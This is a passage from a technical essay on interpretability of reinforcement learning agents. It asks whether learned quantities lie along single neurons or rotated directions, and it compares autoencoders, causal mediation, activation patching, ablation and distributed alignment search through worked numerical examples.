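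Most of the resulting combinations were close to single channels. This is better evidence for channels than a selection by eye, because the algorithm could have returned mixtures. But it returns only nonnegative combinations, and two of these can be perpendicular only if they share no channels. This rules out the rotated driving code, where one direction has a negative weight. Rotating the layer would usually put negative numbers in the table of activations and change which combinations the algorithm could find, so the result depends on the channel axes from the start.

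The researchers also removed the saw feature from the next layer's weights, which was nearly the same as disconnecting one channel. Over 10,000 levels, the share the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to enemies changed little. When the researchers made the saws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.2 percent of levels to them, so the network must have other ways to detect saws, just as the maze agent has other ways to find cheese.

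A channel's meaning can also depend on position in the image. CoinRun displays the agent's speed as shaded squares in the top-left corner, and the feature that detects coins also responds to one of those squares when it is white. If both responses lie along the same combination of channels, no rotation of the channels can separate them, and the meaningful unit is a channel at a particular position rather than the whole channel.

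### What autoencoders and correlated subspaces find

Sparse autoencoders don't favor channels in this way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman. The network has three convolutional layers followed by two layers of 512 ReLU neurons. The autoencoder represents the last of these layers with 2,048 features, at most 50 of which can be active at once.

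Some features have clear meanings. Feature 55 responds when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen, and feature 1410 responds when the player loses its last life. Recognizing that the game is lost should help a Q-network predict future reward, which it has to do. DuPlessie nonetheless finds feature 1410 notable, reasoning that learning the concept should bring no benefit because the agent's moves no longer matter by then.

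The autoencoder could find feature 1410 even if a single neuron signaled the last life, and the feature's direction would then lie along that neuron. Finding the feature therefore doesn't establish DuPlessie's further conclusion that the network must store it in superposition.

DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, repeated the work with 24 networks. Between 70 and 85 percent of the autoencoder features never activated, and 17 of the 24 autoencoders had fewer active features than the layer's 512 neurons. Superposition requires more features than neurons, so these counts are not evidence of it. They don't rule it out either, because an autoencoder can merge features. Feature 63 responds both when the player heads for a power-up and when it has a chance to eat a ghost, although more than a thousand unused features were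 available to separate the two. The figure of 512 may also overstate how many neurons the layer uses, since neurons in Atari agents often stop activating.

Neither paper tests the assumption that features don't line up with neurons. The autoencoder's success doesn't test it, because if the layer were rotated, an autoencoder with correspondingly rotated weights would reach the same error with the same sparsity. The largest weight in each learned feature direction is more informative. In a layer of 512 neurons, a unit-length direction that lines up perfectly with one neuron has a largest weight of 1, while a random one typically has a largest weight of about 0.14. Comparing the learned directions' largest weights with these two values would take little effort once the autoencoder exists.

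In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a meaningful subspace, a set of directions taken together. They trained three kinds of recurrent network with PPO or evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and move toward those that score well. The agents played the same level several times without having their memory reset, so they could explore first and then use what they had learned. Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop.

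The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to relate these loops to behavior. This method finds pairs of directions, one in the hidden state and one in a numerical description of the route, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. For random hidden states constructed to produce the same actions, the correlation dropped sharply after three pairs.

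The researchers tested the causal role of these directions in a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. It had learned through evolution strategies to cross 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only a 3-by-3 window. At the start of an episode, they replaced its memory with one from an agent that already knew the maze, sometimes after randomizing part of that memory.

| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on the best route |
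|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Full memory of the maze | About 50 steps |
| Leading correlated directions kept, the rest randomized | About 50 steps |
| Leading correlated directions randomized, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

Randomizing everything outside the leading subspace did no visible harm, so randomization alone can't explain the damage in the final row. Together, the last two rows are good evidence that the subspace contains the maze information the agent needs.

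The analysis provides no evidence for or against single neurons, though, because it would find the same subspace in new coordinates if the hidden state were rotated. That subspace could mix all the neurons or consist of a few individual ones. Keeping only as many of the best neurons as the subspace has dimensions, and randomizing the others, would distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues report no such test. A GRU's gates act on each neuron separately, which is an architectural reason to try it.

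### Applying one rule to both kinds of unit

A method that examines only neurons or only learned directions can't show whether a code is aligned with the neurons or rotated, because it can find meaningful results in either case. In the rotated driving code, a formula search might label the second neuron "far or fast", which is accurate even though the neuron stores neither distance nor speed separately. In the plain code, an autoencoder might return distance and speed as two learned directions that are just the two neurons. To tell the codes apart, researchers have to apply the same criterion to neurons, learned directions and random directions in the same layer.

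Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, come closest to this. They studied three large policies, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They don't describe these policies as trained by reward, so their results are not evidence about reinforcement learning agents, but the same method would work on them.

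They named a unit after an event, such as "gripper closing next", if the event was true at least 90 percent of the times the unit fired and the unit fired on at least 5 percent of the event's occurrences. The name also had to hold in episodes not used to choose it. On OpenVLA, dozens of autoencoder features passed, but no feedforward neuron did. In 29 of 30 event-layer pairs, the best feature beat the best neuron, usually with about three times the precision.

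Neurons did much better in the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates the actions, where they covered 6 to 8 events per task, compared with 7 to 10 for the autoencoder. However, nearly all of those events applied to the whole planned sequence of actions. For decisions about a single step, the neurons covered one event and the autoencoder covered six. Even within this group of policies, the gap between neurons and directions depends on the network and on the quantity.

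Ahmed and colleagues also applied the rule to single coordinates of a layer's output vector and to random directions. The table gives the number of different events they could identify using each kind of unit.

| Policy and events | Autoencoder features | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA lifting a pot, coming movements | 28–29 | 18–25 | 10 |
| LingBot-VLA lifting a pot, current state | 9–10 | 4 | 4 |
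| $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, all events | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |

The autoencoders had four times as many features as there were coordinates, which gave them more chances to match an event. The last two columns provide something like the random-rotation control missing from most studies of agents. Coordinates did better than random directions on the pot-lifting movements, but not when LingBot-VLA pressed a bell, where coordinates matched 9 to 11 movement events and random directions matched 10. The symmetry argument gives no reason to expect an advantage for coordinates in a residual stream, though language models show a similar weak one.

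A reliable name doesn't establish what a unit does. On OpenVLA, holding a single feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92 percent of steps, for 12 of 14 movements. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the feature named for movement along +x predicted that movement accurately, but holding it at a high value cut the share of steps with that movement from 36 to 6 percent. The same could be true of a neuron with a high-scoring formula, which is another reason to change the neuron itself rather than the state of the game.

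### Architecture and task breadth

The agents differ in so many ways that comparing them can suggest explanations but can't test them.

| Agent | Network | Unit | Comparison with the rival unit | Would the result survive a rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack and LunarLander | Fully connected, 64 ReLU neurons per layer | Neuron | None | Labels would change, but some mixtures might score as well |
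| Driving and walking robots | Fully connected, 256 tanh neurons per layer for driving | Neuron | None | The chosen neurons would change, but steering might still work |
| Cheese maze | 15 convolutional layers | Channel | One channel against 11 together | Only for the group of 11, if the rotation stays within it |
| CoinRun | 5 convolutional layers | Nonnegative mix of channels | Indirect, since most mixes were nearly single channels | No |
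| Ms. Pacman | Convolutional, then 512 ReLU neurons per layer | Autoencoder feature | None | Yes |
| Mazes with memory | GRU | Correlated subspace | None | Yes |
| Robot arms, not presented as trained by reward | Large vision-language-action networks | Autoencoder feature | Neurons, coordinates and random directions | Yes for features, no for the counts of neurons and coordinates |

Single units seem to align most closely with features in the convolutional agents. In the Sokoban agent, for example, single channels predicted the next move as well as probes did. This pattern may partly reflect what researchers tried first, since a channel can be displayed as a picture of the board or screen. Nobody has applied the autoencoder comparison to the maze agent's 128 channels or the formula search to the Ms. Pacman network's 512 neurons.

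Researchers also tend to report the layers and networks that were easiest to interpret. The CoinRun researchers found the other convolutional layers much harder to interpret. They had also reduced the usual 12 convolutional layers to 5, which gathered the object detectors in one layer instead of several. Jiang and colleagues' preference for narrow layers had a similar effect. These results may therefore describe networks that are unusually easy to interpret.

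Of these studies, only the CoinRun one varied task breadth while keeping the architecture fixed. Its researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged whether the features responded consistently to the same objects. On average, they rated 20 percent of features as interpretable with 100 levels and 84 percent with 100,000, with most of the increase coming after 1,000 levels. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind. They also concerned the factorized features, so they suggest that broader training makes features easier to name, but not that it moves quantities onto single channels.

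The other agents show no clear relationship between the variety of situations an agent handles and how readable its neurons are. OpenVLA handles far more varied scenes than the Blackjack agent, yet none of its neurons passed the naming test. However, OpenVLA is also much larger, and Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter test. Blackjack neurons are easy to label partly because a hand has only three variables, so even a mixture of neurons has little else to respond to.

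## What per-neuron causal mediation finds and misses

In causal mediation analysis, a researcher changes what the agent observes and measures how much of the resulting change in its behavior passes through a chosen neuron. The result depends on how the layer distributes information across its neurons, so every neuron can have a small effect even when the layer as a whole determines the action.

### Effects on a single action

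Suppose a driving agent observes a clear road, $x$, and then the same road with a car close ahead, $x'$. One of its neurons has the value $m$ in the first case and $m'$ in the second. Let $Y(x,m')$ be the logit for braking when the agent observes the clear road but an experimenter sets the neuron to $m'$, and define the other combinations in the same way. Running the network four times gives four effects:

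| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total (TE) | $Y(x',m')-Y(x,m)$ | The observation and everything that depends on it |
| Pure indirect (PIE) | $Y(x,m')-Y(x,m)$ | The neuron alone |
| Pure direct (PDE) | $Y(x',m)-Y(x,m)$ | Everything except the neuron |
| Natural indirect (NIE) | $Y(x',m')-Y(x',m)$ | The neuron alone, with the rest already changed |

Suppose the braking logit is 0 on the clear road and 2 with the car ahead. Copying $m'$ into the clear-road run raises the logit to 0.5, and copying $m$ into the run with the car lowers it to 1. The total effect is then 2, the pure indirect effect is 0.5, the pure direct effect is 1, and the natural indirect effect is 1.

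Researchers call both kinds of copying activation patching, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they estimate different quantities:

$$\text{TE}=\text{PIE}+\text{PDE}+\text{INT},\qquad \text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT}.$$

The interaction, INT, is the part of the neuron's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network, and it equals 0.5 in the example. It is zero if everything after the neuron is a weighted sum plus a constant. So when the last hidden layer feeds directly into the policy head, each neuron in that layer has the same effect on a logit in both directions, equal to its outgoing weight times the change in its activation. For neurons in earlier layers, the activation functions that follow can create an interaction.

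The same change in a logit can also affect behavior by different amounts, depending on how certain the agent already is. With two actions, raising one action's logit by 1 moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. The difference between two logits is a better outcome to measure than one logit alone, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

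### Effects on a whole episode

The formulas above compare runs of the network on fixed observations. During an episode, a changed action leads to different observations, which change later actions. Norton's ablation of one neuron in the three-neuron Pong agent measured this cumulative effect, because the final score reflects hundreds of altered decisions and the unfamiliar situations they led to.

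Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, separate immediate effects from delayed ones. Their mediators lie in the environment, not in a network, but the separation works for neurons too. Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy with one neuron ablated, and let $\tilde\pi\to\pi$ mean that the experimenter restores the neuron just before step $t$. The effect on the reward $R_t$ at that step is

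$$\mathbb E^{\tilde\pi}[R_t]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[R_t]=\underbrace{\mathbb E^{\tilde\pi}[R_t]-\mathbb E^{\tilde\pi\to\pi}[R_t]}_{\text{immediate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E^{\tilde\pi\to\pi}[R_t]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[R_t]}_{\text{delayed}}.$$

Suppose ablating a neuron makes the driving agent close in on the car ahead by half a meter per step, starting from 20 meters. The reward doesn't change for 39 steps, and then the agent crashes. If restoring the neuron at the last moment doesn't prevent the crash, the whole loss is a delayed effect. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study that sent phone notifications to medical interns. The immediate effects on mood were not statistically significant, but the delayed effects were, and they made up most of the total.

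An experimenter can also change the neuron at only one step, then either let the agent respond or replay its recorded later actions. A swerve might reduce the return a lot under replay but very little if the agent can correct it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) formalizes this distinction by splitting the effect of a changed action into the part that passes through later actions and the part that passes through changes in the environment's state. The effect on a single action is the better measure for deciding whether a quantity lies along one neuron, because the agent's later corrections don't affect it.

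### One quantity in one, four or sixty-four neurons

Suppose a quantity changes from 0 to 1 between two observations, and this raises a logit by 1. In an aligned code, one neuron holds the quantity and has an outgoing weight of 1, so patching that neuron changes the logit by 1. In a rotated code, each of four neurons has an activation equal to half the quantity and an outgoing weight of ½. Patching any one of them changes the logit by only 0.25, though their total effect is still 1.

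Suppose the agent brakes only when the logit is above 0.6. In the aligned code, patching the neuron into the "off" run triggers braking, and ablating it in the "on" run prevents braking. In the rotated code, patching any one neuron raises the logit only to 0.25, so the agent still doesn't brake, and ablating any one lowers it only to 0.75, so the agent still brakes. Patching all four together triggers braking, and ablating all four prevents it. An analyst who tested one neuron at a time and recorded only the agent's decisions would conclude that none of the four matters.

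With a linear readout, the general rule is simple. If neuron $i$ changes by $\Delta h_i$ and has an outgoing weight $w_i$, its effect is $w_i\,\Delta h_i$, and the effects add up to

$$\sum_i w_i\,\Delta h_i=w\cdot\Delta h.$$

Rotating the layer keeps this sum the same and changes only how it is divided among the neurons. The average effect per neuron is therefore the same in every rotated coordinate system, so only the unevenness of the effects carries information about alignment.

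If 64 neurons contribute equally to the total effect, each accounts for 1/64 of it, or about 1.6 percent. A researcher who keeps only neurons responsible for at least 5 percent of the total will find none, as would happen with any equal split among more than 20 neurons.

Equal shares are a special case, though, and when shares are unequal the cutoff can also produce false discoveries. If the quantity lies along a random direction in the 64-neuron layer and the head reads it along that same direction, about five neurons will typically pass the cutoff and together account for about 35 percent of the effect. A researcher could easily mistake them for a small braking circuit, although the code has no special relationship to any neuron.

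### Redundancy and interaction

Rotation isn't the only reason for a small effect. Four neurons could each hold a complete copy of the quantity while the next layer caps their sum at 1, or the next layer could respond only when all four are on. Patching in both directions distinguishes these cases from a rotated code:

| How the neurons produce the logit | One neuron patched into the "off" run (PIE) | One neuron patched into the "on" run (NIE) | Interaction |
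|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds the quantity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four neurons share it and their contributions add | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four full copies, with the sum capped at 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| All four neurons must be on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four identical neurons whose contributions add would also produce the second row, but patching one of them has different side effects from patching a neuron in a rotated code. If the four neurons encode four quantities in the Hadamard code from the section on measurement, patching one shifts every quantity by 0.25, including three that should have stayed the same. Patching one of four identical neurons shifts only the quantity they all encode. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by also measuring logits that the quantity isn't supposed to affect.

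Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied attention heads, not neurons, in the language model GPT-2 small, and found large interactions on a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The head with the largest pure indirect effect, 2.575, had a natural indirect effect of only 0.294, because its interaction was −2.281. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by the pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by the natural one. The pure indirect effect missed other heads, since it was near zero for those that work only when certain other heads are active.

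Effects were also not additive across groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this preference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is ablated.

How much the two measures disagree depends on the inputs. Their rankings of heads correlated at 0.996 when the paired sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and as low as 0.10 when the sentences differed more. For a policy, this is a reason to use pairs of observations that differ in one variable, such as the distance to the car ahead, rather than pairs drawn at random from an episode.

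Mediation analysis has reached at least one policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) took a PPO-trained agent that flies one aircraft behind another, and trained a second network to reproduce its actions through four named concepts, such as "climb" and "lag pursuit". With one indirect effect $\text{IE}_j$ per concept and a remainder $\text{IE}_\mu$ for interactions, they use

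$$\text{TE}=\text{DE}+\sum_j\text{IE}_j+\text{IE}_\mu.$$

The direct effect, DE, is zero because everything passes through the concepts, and part of the training objective pushes the interactions toward zero. This makes the concepts' effects much easier to interpret. But the mediators belong to the added network, so the results don't show how the original policy distributes its computation across its neurons.

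### Patching and ablation measure different things

Researchers often use patching and ablation as interchangeable tests of importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities even in a simple additive model. If a component has activation $\alpha$ in the run under study and $\alpha'$ in the other run, and its outgoing weight is $\beta$, then

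$$\text{patching changes the output by }\beta(\alpha'-\alpha),\qquad\text{ablation changes it by }-\beta\alpha.$$

A neuron that always equals 5 has no patching effect but can have a large ablation effect. A neuron that is 0 in one run and 1 in the other can have a patching effect, but has no ablation effect if the analyst sets it to zero in the first run. Ablating to the average instead of zero removes the constant neuron's ablation effect, but patching still uses the neuron's value from the other run rather than its average.

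Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one component reverses a decision but ablating any one does not. The agent acts when its total score is positive. Each of four components contributes −½ in the first run and 1 in the second, and a constant 1 is added in both, so the total scores are −1 and 5. Patching one component from the second run into the first raises the first score to 0.5, so the agent acts. Ablating one component changes the scores to −0.5 in the first run and 4 in the second, so neither decision changes.

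Khemais attributes this to redundancy, but the case closely resembles the four-neuron rotated code when we measure scores instead of decisions. Each patch supplies 1.5 of a total difference of 6, again a quarter. Each patch flips the decision because the threshold is only a sixth of the way between the two scores, while in the driving example it is 60 percent of the way. Whether a patch flips the decision therefore depends heavily on the threshold, so flipped decisions are a poor measure of how a quantity is spread over neurons.

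### What only joint patching can detect

Even an exact single-neuron effect may not hold after something else in the network changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyze two components, A and B, where A feeds B. Suppose B's value $b$ is always twice A's value $a$, and both are 0 in the original run. One theory is that the logit equals $b$. Another is that it equals

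$$b+a(b-2a).$$

Patching A makes $b=2a$, and patching B leaves $a=0$, so the extra term is zero in both cases. We therefore can't distinguish the theories by patching A or B alone. Setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 does distinguish them, because the logit is then 0 under the first theory and −2 under the second.

Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of components grows. For connections like this one, Kadu and colleagues consider every theory in which the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the components' values. With two components, single patches leave 30 percent of the dimensions of this space of theories undetermined. With five, they leave 71.4 percent.

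In trained language models, they found that patching one attention output at a time gives weak evidence of the kind of interaction in the example, rather than none. They compared this with patching two outputs together in 185 runs on three models. In 171 of those runs, the interaction's mean-square signal was more than ten times as large under joint patching.

To test whether B's effect survives a change in A from $a_0$ to $a_1$, they measure it twice and subtract:

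$$\big[Y(a_1,b_1)-Y(a_1,b_0)\big]-\big[Y(a_0,b_1)-Y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

When Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head, the effect for one well-known pair of heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit changed by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report large interactions for the same task, but they changed the input to the whole rest of the model. These results are compatible because an effect can be stable under one change and not under the other. A claim about a neuron in a policy should therefore specify what else the experimenter varied.

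### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching a neuron can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual coordinates will eventually do this unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the neuron axes. For example, if they fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle.

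This makes single-neuron patches riskier in a rotated code. In the four-neuron example, the natural activations are always equal and range from 0 to ½. Patching only the first neuron from 0 to ½ gives $(½,0,0,0)$, which never occurs naturally. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2-0.25)$ and adds four times the result to the logit. Its output is zero in every natural state, but the patch raises it to 0.25, which adds 1 to the logit. The patched neuron, which normally contributes 0.25, would then appear to contribute 1.25, more than the whole layer does.

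Grant and colleagues call such effects pernicious and distinguish them from harmless departures that don't affect later layers. They found unnatural activations with all three popular methods they tested, including sparse autoencoders, but they don't conclude that the methods' results are wrong.

In reinforcement learning, patching one neuron can create a situation the agent rarely encounters, even when each neuron has a clear meaning. A competent driving agent slows down as it approaches another car, so its recorded states contain almost no cases of high speed at a short distance. If one neuron encodes distance and another encodes speed, patching a short distance into a fast run creates this combination. The agent has learned to avoid it, so its response there may be unreliable.

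### Sparse circuits in language models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to abandon neurons for learned features too quickly, despite the difficulties so far. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, set all others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

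About 200 feedforward neurons were enough to recover nearly all of it. Circuits made from autoencoder features were just as sparse, although researchers generally expect them to be much smaller. This result depended on two choices.

Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the feedforward layers, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix and found circuits about 100 times smaller, as the symmetry argument would suggest.

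The remaining gap came from the attribution method, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients so that researchers needn't patch every neuron separately. The usual choice, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation gradually from one value to another and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{score}=\Delta v\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial v}\Big|_{v=v_k}.$$

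Here $v_k$ are the intermediate values and $\Delta v$ is the full change. The alternative, RelP, treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier at its current value and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, neurons did as well as autoencoder features.

Four full copies with a capped sum show why such a choice can change the ranking. When all four neurons are on, moving one of them between 0 and 1 leaves the sum at 3 or more, so the gradient is zero throughout and Integrated Gradients gives every neuron a score of zero. Treating the cap as a fixed multiplier of ¼ gives each neuron a score of 0.25, and the scores add up to the full effect. The estimator, rather than the network, can therefore make a code look spread out or a neuron look unimportant.

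On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of just one neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

These results are good evidence that neurons can be practical units for finding circuits. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features and other parts of the network, but not with random rotations of the same activations. The feedforward output isn't such a rotation, since it has far fewer coordinates. The numbers also don't transfer to small policies. A circuit of 200 neurons is tiny in a model with hundreds of thousands, but the common policy with two 64-unit layers has only 128 neurons.

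### Learning which subspace to change

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, drops the assumption that the right unit is a neuron. The analyst first writes down a simple causal model of the task, for example "brake if the car ahead is closer than 10 meters". DAS then looks for a subspace of the layer that plays the role of a variable in that model. If $h$ and $h'$ are the layer's activations in two runs and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, it replaces $h$ with

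$$\hat h=h+PP^\top(h'-h).$$

This copies the part of the activity that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $P$, with the network's weights frozen, until the output matches what the causal model predicts for the swapped variable. Patching a neuron is the special case in which $P$ has a single column along that neuron's axis. In the four-neuron example, DAS could find the direction $(½,½,½,½)$ and measure the full effect of 1.

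*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found subspaces that matched the causal variables perfectly in two small reasoning tasks. These subspaces were easier to interpret than variables assigned to sets of neurons. The analyst has to choose the number of dimensions in each subspace by trial and error, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

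The main objection is that a learned subspace can produce an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but has an outgoing weight of 0. The second is always 0 but has an outgoing weight of 2. The third copies the input and has an outgoing weight of 1, so it alone carries the input to the output.

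When the input changes from 0 to 1, patching along the sum of the first two neurons moves the activity from $(0,0,0)$ to $(½,½,0)$. The output rises by $2\times½=1$, as much as it does when the third neuron is patched. This happens because the first neuron varies with the input and the second, though dormant, is connected to the output. Patching each neuron separately gives the correct effects here, which are 0, 0 and 1.

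The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. Here that leaves only the second neuron's axis. Because that neuron's activation never varies, patching along the axis has no effect, which shows that the original effect depended on the disconnected part. A direction that the network really uses should keep most of its effect.

A learned direction can even have a larger effect than the entire layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this by showing that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, approximately, to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose two neurons both rise by 1 and have outgoing weights of 2 and −1, for a total effect of 1. The largest effect along any single direction is

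$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta h+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert}{2}=\frac{1+\sqrt5\,\sqrt2}{2}\approx2.08,$$

and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1.08. A method that rewards larger effects will pick the first direction, although it doesn't isolate the quantity better than any other.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On one movie-review task, the learned direction in a small language model moved the final output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state. They recommend comparing every learned direction with that effect. In the three-neuron illusion, however, the false route and the whole layer both have an effect of 1, so this comparison wouldn't catch it and both checks are necessary.

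### A test for a policy

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis instead of choosing it in advance. For a small policy, a direct test of the neuron hypothesis would be inexpensive:

1. Fix the outcome before looking at any neuron, for instance the braking logit minus the coasting logit. Collect pairs of observations that differ in one variable, and reserve some episodes for the final measurements.
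2. Patch the whole layer. In a plain feedforward policy this reproduces the total effect exactly, because every path from the observation to the action passes through the layer. A recurrent policy also carries information in its memory, so the experimenter has to patch that too.
3. For groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 neurons, find the group whose joint patch brings the outcome closest to its value under whole-layer patching. Do the same with equally large groups of axes from many random rotations, and with learned subspaces of the same dimension.
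4. Measure all of them on the reserved episodes, patching in both directions and recording the effect on unrelated logits.
5. Repeat everything for agents trained from different random starts, and count agents, not states, as the independent results.

Using one target for all three kinds of unit keeps the learned subspaces from gaining an advantage by overshooting. As in the fairer version of the sparsity control, the experimenter should work with the inputs to the activation function, not its outputs.

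The comparison also has to account for how much each patch disturbs the network's activity. The experimenter can measure this as the distance from the patched activity to the nearest recorded activity, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and then compare neuron groups with rotated groups at similar distances. Scaling all patches to the same length would be a mistake, because in an aligned code a few neurons should account for most of the change in activity, and equal lengths would erase that difference.

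The groups also have to be the same size, as in the Sokoban memory test. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared ablating filters selected for a class in an image classifier with ablating the same number of random filters. Ablating three selected filters reduced accuracy by 11.2 percentage points more than ablating three random ones, and with eight filters the difference was 34.7 points. This control shows the selection found important filters, but it can't replace a comparison with random rotations.

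The rotations also provide a realistic baseline. In a 64-neuron layer where the storage and readout directions coincide, the best four axes of a random rotation account for about 30 percent of the effect. Four neurons that account for 35 percent would therefore be only weak evidence of alignment, whereas 90 percent would be strong evidence.

A quantity is aligned if, in most agents, one neuron recovers nearly as much of the effect as the best learned direction and far more than the best rotated axis. It is rotated if the learned direction recovers the full effect but neurons do no better than rotated axes. If a small group of neurons succeeds where single neurons fail, the group could be a set of copies or a rotated code confined to those neurons. Effects on unrelated logits help to distinguish the two, and the several Sokoban channels for each box direction would be a good test case. If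 patching one way gives very different results from patching the other way, the analyst should test for interactions before interpreting the size of any single effect.
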